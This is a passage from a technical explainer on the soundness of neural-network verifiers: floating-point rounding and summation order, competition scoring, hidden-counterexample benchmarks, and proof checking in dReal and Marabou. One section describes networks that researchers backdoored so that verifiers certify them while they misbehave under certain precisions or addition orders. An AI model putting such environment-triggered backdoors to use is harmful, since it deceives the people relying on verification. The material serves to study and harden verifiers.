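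Interval bounds computed for one order of additions may miss the results of other orders. For (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1, every step is exact and the enclosure is [1, 1], which excludes the 0 that (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ produces in double precision with round-to-nearest. If the deployed network always uses one known order, the verifier can follow that order. Otherwise, its bounds have to cover the results of all possible orders.

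Sorting the numbers does not solve this. Adding 2⁵³ and three copies of 1.25 from largest to smallest gives 2⁵³ + 6, while the opposite order gives 2⁵³ + 4. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the orders that give the smallest and largest sums is NP-hard.

A looser method avoids the search and instead adds a margin to the bounds that covers the rounding error of every summation order. For a sum of n numbers, a standard result in numerical analysis limits this error to about (n − 1)u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is 2⁻⁵³ in double precision and 2⁻²⁴ in single precision. For 1,000 terms between −1 and 1, the margin is at most about 10⁻¹⁰ in double precision but 0.06 in single precision. Later layers can magnify the margin, so the proof may fail.

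### Why many network verifiers skip outward rounding

An interval solver discards a box when its bounds rule out any solution there, so rounding one endpoint the wrong way can make it discard a box that contains a solution. This is more likely with equations, because a solution must satisfy them exactly. Such solvers evaluate formulas one operation at a time, so they can control how each result is rounded.

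Network verifiers spend most of their time multiplying large matrices with libraries that round to the nearest floating-point number. Outward rounding requires computing lower and upper results separately, usually with custom code. JET shows that a GPU can do this, but most network verifiers use standard libraries, which leaves a small risk of error. The risk is low when the bounds satisfy the limit by a wide margin, and higher for problems like SAT-ReLU, whose counterexamples have no margin.

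PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, offers both options. In the competition report by Ladner and colleagues, its developers claim floating-point soundness only for the CPU version, and they use GPUs for large networks. The CPU version's timeouts in the comparison with JET include the slowdown from both safe rounding and slower hardware, so they can't be used to measure either effect separately. For VNN-COMP 2026, the PyRAT team chose a machine with a GPU and finished third.

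Rounding also makes that competition harder to judge. A proof usually applies to the network computed with exact real numbers, but the organisers check a counterexample by running the network in one fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program that runs neural networks. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by up to a small tolerance. This loosened the constraints, as δ-sat does, so a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could both count as correct.

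Since 2026, a counterexample refutes a proof only if it meets every constraint exactly. If its outputs miss a constraint by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool that found it still earns full points, but the counterexample does not count against other tools' proofs. This matters because a tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and earns 10 for a correct one. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict on borderline cases still depends on the software that runs the network.

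### Networks that change behaviour when deployed

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that an attacker could exploit rounding errors to make verifiers give wrong results. Szász and colleagues went further and built networks whose behaviour depends on the computer that runs them. They added neurons to an ordinary MNIST digit classifier that respond to the precision or order of a sum. When these neurons activate, the network's accuracy falls from 98.11% to 0.11%.

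They tested the order-sensitive networks in eight combinations of software library (two options), processor (CPU or GPU) and batch size (one or ten images). With PyTorch on a GPU, the easiest trigger to detect was active for single images but not for batches of ten. They then gave the networks to eight verifiers: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. A verifier passed only if it certified none of 100 test images.

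| Trigger | Settings that activated it | Verifiers that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | the intended precision | all eight |
| Order, easy to detect | 5 of 8 | none |
| Order, harder | 1 of 8 | MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN |
| Order, hardest | 0 of 8 | all eight |

Szász and colleagues attribute the four passes on the harder network to luck, such as some verifiers happening to compute wider bounds. They argue that a verifier should detect even the hardest trigger, because nobody can easily list every order a complex system might use.

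Most of these failures involve proofs that are correct over the real numbers, where the two harder order-sensitive networks behave normally. The exception is the single-precision version of β-CROWN, which certified a network designed to misbehave in double precision. By design, that network also misbehaves in exact arithmetic, so its proof is false.

The authors conclude that no verifier they know of is sound for deployed networks in general, and that verification must take the deployment environment into account. They do not offer a verifier that does this, but they consider a fixed, fully known environment the most promising case because bound propagation can then follow the same operations. Jia and Rinard also suggest quantized networks, which can use integers instead of floating-point numbers. Integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as no sum exceeds the available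 range.

In these experiments, the attacker can choose the network's weights. The experiments show that a proof about the real-number network cannot rule out a deliberate backdoor, but they do not measure how often rounding changes the decisions of ordinary networks.

### Testing verifiers with hidden counterexamples

Programming errors can also cause verifiers to give false proofs. Such errors are hard to notice when one tool reports a proof and no other tool can find a counterexample. In VNN-COMP 2023, for example, Marabou reported every problem in a vision transformer benchmark as verified, but these results later turned out to be unsound.

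Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, address this by training networks with counterexamples known in advance. For each chosen input, they pick a random point near the edge of the allowed region and a wrong class for it. They then train the network towards two conflicting goals:

- It should misclassify the chosen point, but only by a small margin.
- It should classify other points in the region correctly, including those found by repeated attacks.

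Training the network to resist new attacks tended to make it vulnerable to old ones again, so the training reuses the attacks from the last 300 passes through the data. Afterwards, the researchers run much stronger attacks and remove every problem whose counterexample those attacks find. In two networks they examined, the remaining counterexamples lay on average less than 0.001 from points the network classifies correctly.

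The benchmark has 26 small networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. It also includes ordinary problems, so developers cannot assume every property is false. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of false proofs. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou did not support the vision transformers, so they were tested on 186 of the counterexamples.

| Verifier | False proofs | Networks affected |
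|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 10 | average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 10 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 | average pooling |
| Marabou 2023 | 29 | tanh, vision transformers |
| Marabou 2024 | 0 | |
| PyRAT | 0 | |

Average pooling replaces each small patch of an image with its mean. The library auto_LiRPA, which α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use, assumed that neighbouring patches never overlap or leave gaps, so it gave wrong bounds without warning when they did. Its developers fixed the error after receiving the test cases, and both verifiers adopted the fix. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in how their program uses the optimization solver Gurobi, but the cause remains unknown.

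The pooling error would have occurred in exact arithmetic too, so outward rounding could not have prevented it. A score of zero does not prove that a verifier is sound, because one that always timed out would also score zero.

VNN-COMP adopted a version of the benchmark in 2025. Kaulen and colleagues state that every problem in it has a counterexample, which makes false proofs easy to spot. However, disclosing this removes the original protection against developers knowing the answers.

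### How dReal records a proof

A benchmark can expose errors, but it cannot show that a particular answer is correct. For that, a solver can output a proof that a simpler program, the checker, examines. Gao and colleagues added this feature to dReal after encountering a serious bug in a standard C library. The bug was triggered by rounding upwards, which interval solvers do to guard against rounding errors. The library returned more than 10⁵³ for sin(−2.437592), whose true value is about −0.65.

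dReal's proof is a tree whose root is the claim that the initial box contains no solution. Each contraction or split divides a claim about a box into claims about smaller boxes. The checker then has two kinds of facts to confirm: that the smaller boxes cover the larger one, and that some constraint fails throughout each discarded box.

For the earlier example, y = x and y = x² with x in [1.5, 2] and y in [1, 2], the proof discards three slices:

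| Range of x | Enclosure of y − x² |
|---|---|
| [1.7, 2] | [−3, −0.89] |
| [1.6, 1.7] | [−1.89, −0.56] |
| [1.5, 1.6] | [−1.56, −0.25] |

None of the enclosures contains zero, and the slices cover the whole range of x, so the proof is complete. Checking it does not require knowing why dReal chose these slices.

dReal may use stronger methods than the checker's interval arithmetic, so the checker cannot always confirm a step directly. It then splits the box and sends the pieces back to dReal as new problems, with a smaller δ if necessary. dReal returns more detailed proofs, and the process repeats. It can be slow because the number of pieces may grow exponentially.

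With checking limited to 300 seconds, this process confirmed 72 of dReal's 107 "unsat" answers on the Kepler formulas. The table shows five of these formulas, each with six variables.

| Arithmetic operations | Solving time (seconds) | Lines in the proof | Result of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 1.74 | 2,145,155 | confirmed in 204 seconds |
| 2,767 | 0.14 | 711 | confirmed in 21 seconds |
| 834 | 0.02 | 18 | confirmed in 1.9 seconds |
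| 90 | 5.03 | 6,281,203 | not confirmed |
| 573 | 0.01 | 11 | not confirmed, after creating 8,191 subproblems |

Checking the first two proofs took more than 100 times as long as finding them. The last row shows that even a short proof can be hard to check, because one line may rely on a bound that simple interval arithmetic can reproduce only on very small boxes. An answer that the checker does not confirm may still be correct. The checker was an ordinary program, and Gao and colleagues left implementing it in a proof assistant to future work.

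### Certificates from Marabou

Proofs are easier to check for networks with ReLU activations, because each case leads to linear constraints. By the Farkas lemma, when linear constraints have no solution, some combination of them gives an obvious contradiction.

Suppose a network's output is y = 2f₂ − f₁, where the hidden neurons satisfy f₁ ≥ 0 and f₂ ≤ 1, and a counterexample needs y ≥ 4. Take the equation 2f₂ − f₁ − y = 0 and add three quantities that cannot be negative:

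(2f₂ − f₁ − y) + 2(1 − f₂) + f₁ + (y − 4) = −2.

The left side must be at least zero, so no counterexample exists. The certificate consists only of the multipliers 1, 2, 1 and 1. Checking them takes a few multiplications and additions, even if the search for them was long.

If no single combination works, Marabou splits a ReLU into its active and inactive cases. Its certificate is a tree of these splits with a list of multipliers at each leaf. The checker confirms that each split covers both cases of a ReLU in the problem and that the multipliers at each leaf produce a contradiction.

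The first checker for these certificates was a C++ program that used floating-point arithmetic. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote a new one in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover. The new checker uses exact arithmetic, and they proved in Imandra that whenever it accepts a certificate, the constraints have no solution.

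Both checkers were tested only on certificates smaller than 5 MB, which excluded 17 of the 293 for collision avoidance and 33 of the 213 for robot navigation. Both accepted every certificate in the test. The times are averages in seconds.

| Problem | ReLU neurons | Certificates | Marabou | C++ checker | Imandra checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 137 | 276 | 5.40 | 0.003 | 24.64 |
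| Robot navigation | 32 | 180 | 5.62 | 0.03 | 26.72 |

Desmartin and colleagues report a slowdown of 4.56 to 4.76 times, which is the ratio of checking time to solving time. Solving and checking together therefore take about 5.6 to 5.8 times as long as solving alone. They attribute the slowdown to exact arithmetic and simple data structures such as lists, and expect faster data structures to help. They tested small networks and disabled some of Marabou's optimizations because the certificates did not cover them, so the results do not show that the method would work for large networks.

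The Kepler proofs were harder to confirm than Marabou's certificates because they depend on facts about square roots and inverse trigonometric functions that must hold at every point in a box. Checking a Marabou certificate requires only exact linear arithmetic at each leaf of the proof tree. A certificate for a sigmoid network would also need to include a proof of the linear bounds on each sigmoid.

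### What remains trusted

A checked proof removes the need to trust the solver's search, including its splitting rules and numerical shortcuts. Several other parts can still be wrong:

- **The encoding.** The Imandra checker starts from a list of constraints, not from the network file. If the program that writes those constraints misreads a pooling layer, the checker may accept a flawless proof about a different function.
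- **The network file.** The deployed network must have the same weights as the verified one. Converting the weights to a lower precision after verification creates a different network.
- **The specification.** A checker cannot tell whether the property is the right one. Even a checked proof would not have revealed the incorrect equilibrium in the path-following controller.
- **The checker.** Even a verified checker depends on the theorem prover, the compiler and the hardware.

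Exact checking also does not prove that the deployed network, which rounds its results, satisfies the property. Marabou's certificates are based on exact weighted sums, so a network that violates the property only when it adds terms in a particular order could still have a valid certificate. To cover the deployed network, the constraints must include its rounding errors and every summation order it may use.
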